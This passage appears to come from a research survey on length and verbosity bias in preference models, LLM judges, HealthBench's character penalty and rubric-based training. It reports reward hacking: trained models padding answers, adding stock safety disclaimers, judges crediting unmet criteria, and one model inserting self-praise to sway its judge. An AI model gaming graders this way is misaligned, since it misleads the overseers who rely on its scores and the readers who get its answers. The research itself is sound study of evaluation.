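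The preference models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people did in 33.7%. The models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. Models and people differed least on structure: the models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, and people chose them about as often. On vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the pairs. The preference models chose the flattering answer no more often than people did, but the three judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

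Differences in the models' instructions probably explain most of why people disliked longer answers here but preferred detailed ones in Hu, Song and colleagues' study. Asking for detail encourages a model to add content, while GPT-4o was told here to make the answer longer and change nothing else. It sometimes added information anyway. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds jogging, cycling and "30 minutes daily". The longer versions are therefore not pure padding, and some of the models' votes for them may have been reasonable.

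The human verdicts on length are also not very reliable. After the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits, 89 pairs remained. The reported agreement rate implies that all three people agreed on only 14 of them, about as many as random voting would produce. The overall preference for shorter answers is too large to be chance, but the verdict on any one pair could easily have gone the other way. Miscalibration on length therefore partly measures noise in the human votes.

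### Where the preference comes from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the bias in a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from the collection used to train all four preference models. Annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one contained it. On the test pairs, the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the preference models' choices and −0.12 with people's, averaged over the five features. A preference model may therefore turn a slight tendency in its training data into a strong one.

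This explanation works better for jargon than for length. The correlation between length and human choice was about the same in the training sample as on the test pairs, where people tended to choose the shorter answer. The sample therefore doesn't show why these models favor longer answers.

Hu, Song and colleagues found that the chosen answers in 14 widely used preference datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones, which could teach preference models to favour length. They also had ten preference models score GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Because detailed answers also contain more information, neither result shows whether the preference is for length or for content.

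### Retraining on counterexamples

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the preference model on the edited pairs, using 1,000 of them for length. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
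|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining worked well for vagueness and jargon, but less well for length. Afterwards, the models chose the longer answer about 45% of the time, which is closer to people's 34%, but they hardly agreed with people more often on individual pairs. Disagreement fell by 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. Noisy human votes may be one reason. Another may be that a preference model can fit the new training pairs by marking down length in general, without learning to recognize when extra text is useless. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of preference models, stayed about the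 same, so the retraining did no obvious harm.

### Overcorrection

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* leaves the preference model unchanged and adjusts its scores afterwards. It estimates the average reward for answers of each length and subtracts it. Suppose answers of around 300 words average 4 points and answers of around 50 words average 1. A 300-word answer with 5 points then scores +1, and a 50-word answer with 2.5 points scores +1.5, so the short answer ranks higher. Across 33 preference models, the method raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average. But if longer answers are better on average, the subtraction removes that difference too.

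Two 2026 papers describe what happens when such corrections go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which balancing the training data for length, or training a separate part of the model to absorb it, weakened the link between length and reward. These methods also made the preference models less accurate and more than doubled their failures on prompts for which annotators wanted the longer answer. Hu, Song and colleagues' argument would predict this loss. *Reward Bias Substitution* itself argues that pressure removed from one bias shifts to others, so a model that can no longer gain from length may use more formatting or flattery instead.

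*One Bias After Another* tested preference models on mathematics solutions and found that an older model rewarded wordiness while a newer one penalized it. Its standard is that extra words shouldn't make a model choose a wrong answer over a right one, which doesn't require the model to ignore length entirely. Mathematics suits this test because a correct solution can be shortened or lengthened and remain correct. Most questions lack such a fixed standard of correctness, so someone has to decide whether the added text is worth reading.

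*BiasReducer* (2026) separates two biases that most corrections merge: length bias, a preference for longer or shorter answers regardless of quality, and verbosity bias, a preference for unnecessary detail or repetition. A preference model without length bias could still have verbosity bias. For example, it could score the repetitive one of two answers with the same word count higher, which no correction based on word counts would detect.

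## HealthBench's charge for long answers

AlpacaEval and Arena correct for length when a judge or a voter compares two answers. A benchmark that grades answers one at a time can more simply subtract points for every extra character. OpenAI does this on its health benchmarks, and several developers have since published scores with and without the subtraction.

### What the benchmarks grade

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations in which a member of the public or a health professional asks for help, and the model being tested writes the next reply. Physicians wrote the grading criteria, some of which subtract points for mistakes. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations on which even strong models scored poorly.

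HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. Its 525 conversations come from a pool of 15,079 that clinicians had with a chatbot. The clinician wanted advice on a patient's care in 236 conversations, help with research in 147, and writing such as a note or leaflet in 142. In 191 of the 525, the clinician was trying to make the model fail.

Judges seem to apply this kind of criterion about as consistently as physicians do. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) compared 29,511 verdicts by the model Gemma-4-31B with physicians' verdicts. Agreement between the model and the physicians was 0.698, and agreement among the physicians was 0.672, where 1 is perfect. Even if the verdicts are reliable, a longer reply has more chances to meet criteria that reward including something.

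OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains why HealthBench penalises long answers. The company accepts that a longer answer may be better if it adds valuable information, but warns that unnecessary length makes answers less useful to patients and clinicians, and that developers could use length to raise scores without improving anything.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, saw the same effect on a Chinese benchmark that also uses physicians' criteria. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer was about 505 characters when concise and 1,905 when detailed, and Qwen3.8-Max's was about 825 and 2,520. Both models scored higher as their answers got longer.

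### The formula and its rates

On a scale from 0 to 1, the charge on HealthBench Professional is:

adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

Length is the number of characters in the final answer, and c, the adjustment per character, is 0.0000294. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, that is 1.47 points for every 500 characters. An answer loses points for each character above 2,000, which is somewhat over 300 words of English, and gains points for each character below that.

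OpenAI uses a different rate for each set of questions.

| Set | Points per 500 characters | Charge on a 4,000-character answer |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that physicians agreed on. Models already score about 95 there, which may be why extra text earns so little.

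To estimate the rates, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted an adjustment that is linear in length. Each rate seems to match the points a typical OpenAI model gains from writing more. If turning up the verbosity raises the model's score by 1.47 points per 500 characters, subtracting 1.47 points cancels the gain. The extra text presumably included some useful content as well as padding, so the penalty cancels the gains from both. A longer answer still scores higher after the penalty if its extra text meets more criteria per character than the extra text in OpenAI's experiment did.

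On HealthBench Professional, extra length lowers an answer's score even below the 2,000-character mark. The formula is linear, so the mark cancels out when two answers to the same question are compared, and only the difference in their lengths affects the adjustment. If both answers meet the same criteria, a 1,000-character answer scores 2.94 points higher than a 2,000-character one, and the same gap separates a 4,000-character answer from a 5,000-character one.

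In the first section's basil example, the padded answer is a little over 400 characters longer than the other. If both met every criterion, the padded answer would score about 1.2 points lower at the rate for HealthBench Professional and about 2.5 points lower at the rate for HealthBench. A rubric limited to content would have scored them equally, so the charge does penalize padding, but only lightly. Suppose a rubric has 50 positive points and one criterion is worth 5 of them, or 10 points on the 100-point scale. Meeting that criterion offsets the charge for about 3,400 extra characters on HealthBench Professional and about 1,700 on HealthBench. A model that is unsure what the physicians wanted can still raise its score by adding several paragraphs of guesses if one of them is right.

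### What happens to gains from training

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six general models on medical questions and answers, and all six then wrote longer answers. Apertus-70B's average answer on HealthBench grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters, and its score rose by about 10 points, from 39.4 to 49.3. With HealthBench's deduction for length, its score rose by only 4.6 points, from 35.7 to 40.3.

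They applied a rate of 1.47 to the original HealthBench questions, but OpenAI uses that rate for HealthBench Professional. Its rate for the original questions is about twice as high. The last column below uses the higher rate for the same answers, based on their average lengths.

| Model | Extra characters after fine-tuning | Gain before the charge | Gain at 1.47 per 500 | Gain at 2.99 per 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
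| Apertus-70B | 1,810 | +10.0 | +4.6 | −0.8 |
| Apertus-8B | 3,380 | +16.1 | +6.1 | −4.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2,030 | +15.0 | +9.1 | +2.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,301 | +3.5 | −3.3 | −10.3 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2,509 | +15.3 | +8.0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 760 | +0.8 | −1.4 | −3.7 |

With a length penalty rate of 1.47 points, four of the six models improved, but at 2.99 points only OLMo-2-32B clearly did. Whether the training appears to have worked therefore depends heavily on the rate.

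The judge was also different, so it's hard to say which rate suits these scores. OpenAI's original judge, GPT-4.1, gave the model gpt-oss-120b 53.0 on HealthBench. Gemma-4-31B, the judge in the table above, gave it 59.9, and a third judge gave it 69.3. A judge that marks criteria as met more readily may also give more or less credit for each extra paragraph, so a rate fitted with one judge may be wrong for another.

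Other results suggest that fine-tuning did improve Apertus-70B. On four of the models, including this one, completeness improved most (by 19 to 32 points), but accuracy also rose by 4 to 7 points. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had three judge models compare answers to 516 short patient cases, and took the majority verdict. The judges preferred the fine-tuned Apertus-70B to the original in 89.7% of cases, counting ties as half. Two of the judges were also tested for a preference for length, and for this model, a bigger difference in length had almost no effect on the strength of their preference. They could still have favoured the longer answer by a fixed amount, which would have helped the fine-tuned model because it usually wrote more. Even so, these results make it doubtful that the training method achieved nothing, as the higher rate would imply.

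The same fine-tuning also had a cost that the completeness scores hide. Scores for communication quality fell on four of the six models.

### How rankings change

The penalty for long answers can reverse the ranking of models with similar scores. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B, their own fine-tuned version of it, and MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version.

| Model | Average length | Score before the charge | Score after the charge |
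|---|---|---|---|
| Their version | 5,509 | 56.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4,749 | 55.4 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 4,274 | 54.8 | 48.1 |

Before the length penalty, the model with the longest answers ranked first of the three and the model with the shortest ranked last. The penalty reversed the order. A small penalty was enough because only 1.4 points had separated the three models. The higher penalty rate would give the same order with wider gaps.

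OpenAI's own models also rank differently when long answers are penalised. The company's May 2026 system card gives both scores and the average length for four versions of its Instant models, which answer quickly with little or no prior reasoning.

| Model | HealthBench before | HealthBench after | Characters | Professional before | Professional after | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 50.8 | 49.6 | 2,208 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 2,973 |
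| GPT-5.2 Instant | 51.5 | 50.6 | 2,145 | 38.3 | 35.7 | 2,872 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 47.9 | 49.6 | 1,724 | 33.8 | 32.9 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 51.4 | 1,922 | 40.7 | 38.4 | 2,775 |

On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 Instant scored higher than GPT-5.5 Instant before the length penalty and lower after it. GPT-5.3 Instant trailed GPT-5.1 Instant by 2.9 points before the penalty but tied with it afterwards, because it wrote nearly 500 fewer characters. On HealthBench Professional, the penalty did not change the models' ranking.

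The charge also changes how much a new version appears to improve. GPT-5.5 Instant beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 3.0 points on HealthBench before the charge and 1.8 after it. On HealthBench Professional, the lead fell from 6.9 points to 5.5. GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer answers on both sets, but most of its lead remained after the charge.

More capable models score much higher on HealthBench Professional. According to the software company Vellum, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4 after the deduction for length and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9 and Fable 5.1 scored 56.6. Astra's score may be out of date because it predates a correction. OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench values on September 22 after finding a misconfiguration, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model directory LLM Reference also warns that OpenAI's official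 score for GPT-5.6 Sol is not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards.

### Writing answers to suit the charge

Penalising length gives developers a reason to shorten answers. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a medical system they built that passes each question through several model roles, including a researcher, a specialist, a writer and a final checker. Its answers to HealthBench Professional averaged 4,383 characters, which lowered its score by about 7 points. To shorten the answers, Cruz and Rey-Blanco told the writer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and the checker to trim anything above 3,000.

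The system was instructed to "cut verbosity, never content". It had to remove transitions, introductory prose and headings that sat above a single sentence, but keep drug names and doses, score thresholds, time limits, warning signs and possible diagnoses. These instructions are close to a working definition of padding for medical answers.

The average answer fell to 2,789 characters, and the adjusted score from GPT-5.4, the benchmark's usual judge, rose from 61.7 to 62.7. Cruz and Rey-Blanco call this a net win. They argue that the cuts didn't remove required content, citing in part a drop in the number of answers scoring zero from 83 to 80.

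Their figures suggest otherwise. Cutting 1,594 characters reduces the charge by about 4.7 points, so if the answers had met the same criteria as before, the score would have risen by about 4.7 points. It rose by 1.1. The score before the charge must therefore have fallen by roughly 3.6 points, from about 68.7 to about 65.0. A count of zeros misses this loss, because an answer can drop several required details and still score above zero. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the shorter answers a lower score than the longer ones, 65.9 compared with 67.7, according to the paper's tables. (A footnote gives the two figures in the opposite order.)

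Part of this may be noise. Cruz and Rey-Blanco put the standard error of a score at about 2.3 points, although the error on a difference is probably smaller when both versions answer the same questions. But the most likely explanation is that the system, despite its instructions, cut some of what the physicians wanted along with the padding. The smaller length penalty on the shorter answers then more than made up for the lost points. No clinicians compared the two versions, so it is unknown whether they would also prefer the shorter answers.

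The team chose its target length after checking how scores varied with length in its own data. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 47, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute to missing content. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 71. Cruz and Rey-Blanco call these "rubric scores", which suggests they exclude the length penalty. If so, answers in the longest band earn 3 points more than those in the middle band but lose about 6 more to the penalty, so aiming for the middle band makes sense.

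These averages don't show what would happen if the system shortened or lengthened a given answer, because the short and long answers respond to different questions. A model may write little because it refuses a request, misunderstands it or knows nothing about the subject, and any of these would lower the score even if brevity itself did not. An earlier version of the system gives slightly better evidence, because the questions stayed the same. When the team switched to a newer, more concise model, whose cardiology answers were 35% shorter, the overall score fell by about 1.6 points. But that fall is within the margin of error, and the two models differ in more than length.

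### The case for and against a price per character

The main advantage of HealthBench's length penalty is that no judge has to recognize padding. Judges did badly at that in Shaib and colleagues' tests, whereas any program can count characters. The penalty is also transparent, because OpenAI publishes the rate, the unadjusted score and the average length. Readers can therefore undo the adjustment or try another rate, as in the table of fine-tuned models above. The regression behind AlpacaEval's length control is much harder to check by hand.

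This simple formula treats every character alike. HealthBench Professional deducts 0.6 points for 200 characters, whether they contain pleasantries or a warning about a dangerous drug interaction. The answer gains far more than it loses if the rubric has a criterion for the interaction, but if the physicians didn't think of it, the formula penalises the warning as padding. Cruz and Rey-Blanco raise this objection about references, caveats and patient-specific details. The objection is sound, although they had an interest in a lighter penalty because their system wrote long answers.

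The credit for short answers also rewards empty ones. By the formula, an empty reply that met no criteria, good or bad, would receive 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 20.2 on HealthBench Hard after the charge, so an empty reply would earn more than three-quarters of its score. No serious developer would submit empty replies, but a weak model does gain from short answers. In Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' results, the original OLMo-2-32B scored 0.0 on HealthBench Hard before the charge and 0.6 after it, even at their lower rate. Giving no credit below some minimum length would fix this, but it would also remove the reward for good answers that are very short.

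A single penalty rate also has to serve questions that need very different amounts of text. A discharge summary has to be longer than an answer about a dose, however concise the model is. This matters less when every model answers the same questions, because they all face the same long tasks. It matters more across languages, because a Chinese character carries much more meaning than an English letter, so the same advice would be penalised less in Chinese.

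Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest having clinicians check how quality varies with length, testing whether a curve fits better than a straight line, and leaving references and supplementary material out of the count. The clinician check would address the biggest gap. OpenAI's rates come from how much a judge's score rises when its models write more, which depends on the rubric and the judge. They don't measure how much extra reading a clinician would accept for one more useful detail, and could be too high or too low by that standard.

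## Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

HealthBench penalises length because longer answers tend to meet more of its criteria. Without such a penalty, a model trained on rubrics can learn to write much more than readers need. Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). Reward hacking means raising a model's training score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

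An answer can score too high on a rubric in two ways. The judge may credit it with criteria it doesn't meet, or may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something that matters, such as whether the answer is padded.

### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. They trained the model much as Gunjal and colleagues did, with a judge scoring 16 answers to each prompt.

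Medicine and science each had one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 evaluated the results but took no part in training. On the original model's answers, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92% in each subject.

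The panel is a better check on the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, than on the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers also compared all five models with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using a measure where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, no worse than the panel, so when the two disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right. GPT-4o-mini scored only 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

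### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

To measure undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

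| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The problem also appeared in larger models. With the weak judge, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 showed nearly the same rise on medical prompts.

The rate could also rise simply because the judge's random mistakes make up more of the new credit as genuine improvements run out. But the medical model trained with the weak judge did eventually get worse. Its score on 1,000 HealthBench questions rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 and stayed close to that.

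The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits into three types of error. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says to trim the stems and change the water every two days | "Trim the stems." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains that cold blackens the leaves | "Keep the basil out of the fridge." |
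| Accepting a related point | 29.4% | Says to change the water every two days | "Herbs need good water." |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same. A judge that makes them may give a model credit for discussing a subject without making the specific point. This could be one reason answers grew more under the weak judge. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, while science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long.

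*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between judges for newer Qwen3 models trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-4o-mini's score for the largest model rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% and then fell.

They partly blame generic criteria that recur across prompts. A model can satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. To prevent any single shortcut from always earning reward, they ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step. Ignoring about half of the criteria narrowed the average late-training gap between the two judges from 37 points to 30 in science, but only from 40 to 38 in medicine.

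### A rubric that leaves out padding

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much an omission from the rubric matters when the judge is strong. The panel of three judges compared answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

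The panel reached a clear majority verdict both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts. On 304 of those (70%), it chose the trained model when it used the rubric and the original model when it didn't.

The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The last column shows the changes when the same two models answered HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
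|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Conciseness fell by almost three times as much as completeness rose. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training.

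The overall rating fell in every run, though less with the strong judge. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31.

The panel's instructions probably influenced these ratings. They had no criteria specific to the question, but they included conciseness, defined as "information density, no unnecessary padding". They also required judges to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment shows that leading models can mark down padded answers when instructed to, at least when one answer is nearly three times as long as the other. It doesn't show which answer they would rate higher under neutral instructions, and no people compared the answers.

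The correctness rating also depends partly on length. The instructions tied it to the number of false claims, with five or more getting the lowest rating. A long answer can therefore get a worse rating than a short one even if the same share of its claims is false. During training, answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more false claims, but the false share was no higher.

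### What the rubrics asked for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the model wrote more because the rubrics mostly rewarded inclusion. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

| Type of criterion | Group | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
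|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific claim | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists required items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something specified | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Is verifiably correct | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

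Overall, the share of presence-based criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Safety disclaimers showed the largest gain. They carried only 8.4% of the weight but accounted for about a fifth of the total rise in the rubric score. Advice to see a doctor takes one sentence and fits almost any medical answer, so a model can learn to add it even where the reader has no use for it.

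The share of weight that discourages padding is hard to determine. It may be well below 8.6%, since that figure includes criteria about false claims. But the paper might count a criterion that asks for concise wording as style, which it treats as presence-based.

It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could be padded. Someone who knows how to store basil can quickly write down the facts a good answer needs. But a padded answer might repeat its advice about the fridge, recount the plant's history, add a pesto recipe or warn that kitchens differ. The rubric's author would have to guess which of these a model will include.

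A general criterion against unnecessary text would cover every kind of padding, but the judge would have to recognize padding without more specific guidance. A yes-or-no criterion also penalizes padding only once, however much the answer contains.

Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the pitfalls from their rubrics left the trained model's score on a HealthBench subset unchanged at 37.2%. They give a similar explanation, suggesting that their model-written pitfalls were too vague or irrelevant, because writing good ones requires anticipating how a model will fail.

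Avoiding some pitfalls even requires more text. In the example about treating a patient's acidosis, the pitfall is failing to mention the risks of correcting it too fast. The test could also have missed a benefit, because HealthBench mostly rewards inclusion and its scores would not necessarily rise if answers became more concise.

### Why the evidence is only correlational

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. They compared answers to the same prompts at eight points in training. Answer length correlated with the share of presence-based criteria met (0.53) but almost not at all with the share of absence-based criteria met.

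This fits their explanation, but it fits others too. Length and presence-based scores both rose during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The average absence-based score barely changed, so there was little variation for length to correlate with. The researchers also ran each combination of subject and judge only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

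HealthBench's criteria are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, and the trained model's ratings fell less there. Mahmoud and colleagues see this as consistent with their explanation. But they tested the same trained model on HealthBench and didn't train a new one on its rubrics, so the balance of those rubrics can't have affected how the model wrote. HealthBench's different questions could explain the smaller drop just as well. Another possible cause is the way training adds up the criteria. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), answers grew about twice as long when a formula combined the criteria as when a judge gave one overall score.

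Better evidence would come from changing the rubrics and training again. The researchers propose changing the rubric weights, adding criteria against specific faults, or updating the rubrics during training.

### Health-SCORE, where answers got shorter

Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses physicians' criteria from one part of HealthBench into 29 general ones. For each prompt, a model picks the criteria that apply, about 11 or 12 on average, and a judge scores the answers against them. Under criterion 10, a response should not be "long, redundant, verbose", or contain unnecessary information.

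| Model | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Original model | 683 |
| Trained on five fixed criteria | 601 |
| Trained on the physicians' own criteria | 425 |
| Trained on Health-SCORE | 364 |

Criterion 10 may have helped shorten answers, but it can't explain all the results in the table, because answers also got shorter with the other two sets of criteria. The physicians' criteria fit Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation least well. HealthBench as a whole mostly rewards inclusion, yet training on this part of it shortened the average answer by more than a third.

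One reason may be that this part of HealthBench is about handling health data, and many of its tasks call for staying close to the information supplied. In the paper's example, a user asks the model to reformat a few facts about a child's ear infection as a clinical note. The original model invents examination findings and adds advice on painkillers. The trained model writes a few lines and sticks to the user's facts. Its note scores 0.82, while the original model's scores −0.25.

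Health-SCORE also included the criteria in the model's instructions during training, so the model could follow the request for brevity directly, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues showed the rubric only to the judge. Health-SCORE's training and evaluation together took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with nearly 600 for each of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, so its model had less opportunity to exploit the rubric.

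The paper doesn't report results without criterion 10, so its effect is unknown. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues also warn that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts, such as stock phrases.

### Criteria written to deter gaming

Some developers add criteria to every rubric to discourage gaming. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the project, the model began adding remarks that could mislead the judge, such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer be free of odd artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation and that its last sentence not be cut off.

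They illustrate the effect with a teacher's request for up to five jokes about numbers. A model trained with the two criteria writes a short introduction and five jokes. A model trained without them explains in brackets which requirements each joke meets, tells the teacher it has followed the instructions, revises one joke, and then reprints the whole set more than once.

He et al. say that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is qualitative. They don't report how much shorter answers became or how often the remarks still appeared. The criteria also carried more weight than usual, because the model earned a reward only if it met every one. In a weighted rubric with 20 other criteria, failing one might lower the reward by only a few percent. Self-praise is also easy to spot, and a judge that detects it might still miss a fact restated in new words.

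*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) adds a broader criterion to every checklist, requiring that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information. The researchers added it after early experiments in which models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a criterion like this with a change to the reward. They used RubricHub rubrics to train the same base model that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. GPT-5.4 then compared the model's answers from before and after training, using the panel's rubric-free instructions. With the usual reward, the trained model won only 10.6% of comparisons on medical prompts. This reproduces the main finding of Mahmoud and colleagues with a different training judge.

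Their alternative, called FORK, combines two quantities:

- Recall is the usual rubric score, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.
- Precision is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

To decide which sentences are necessary, a judge matches them to the criteria. Each criterion has one credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer. With equal emphasis on both quantities, the reward is:

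reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a rubric gives credit only for advice to stand basil in water and keep it out of the fridge, and an answer has four correct sentences: "Stand the stems in water. Keep the basil out of the fridge. Avoid refrigeration. Basil reached Europe from India." The first sentence gets 1 credit, the two about the fridge get 0.5 each, and the last gets none. With a threshold of 0.5, three of the four sentences count as necessary, so precision is 0.75. Recall is 1, and the reward is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75, or 0.86. The first two sentences alone would get a reward of 1. The usual reward would be 1 for both versions.

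At a threshold of 0.6, neither sentence about the fridge would count as necessary, although the reader needs one of them, and the reward would fall to 0.4.

FORK made answers 2.6 times shorter than the usual reward did, and they met about as many criteria. The trained model's win rate against the original rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on medical prompts and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. Ryu and colleagues also tried adding two general criteria, for necessity and correctness, and giving absence-based criteria more weight. FORK had higher precision than either change.

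The researchers changed the reward and the answers got shorter, which is stronger evidence that the missing penalty matters than a correlation would be. But FORK rewards necessity and correctness together, so the improvement in win rate isn't due to brevity alone. The comparison also somewhat favors FORK, because the judge's instructions cover the same qualities that FORK rewards.

FORK also uses the rubric to determine what is necessary, so, like HealthBench's length penalty, it penalizes a useful warning that no criterion mentions. The judges that Ryu and colleagues considered for training agreed only moderately with stronger models about which sentences were necessary, but more closely about which were correct.

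## How adding up criteria pays for unrequested material

Mahmoud and colleagues trace padding to the content of rubrics, since most criteria reward including something. The September 2026 paper *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it more to how the criteria are combined. When a formula adds up the criteria that an answer meets, the answer can make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones, which the paper calls compensation.

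### How easy points replace the vital one

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and a judge scores two replies against a rubric with five criteria. The first reply says only, "If your baby is under three months old, get medical help now." The second gives several paragraphs of home advice but never says when to see a doctor.

| Criterion | Weight | One-sentence reply | Home-advice reply |
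|---|---|---|---|
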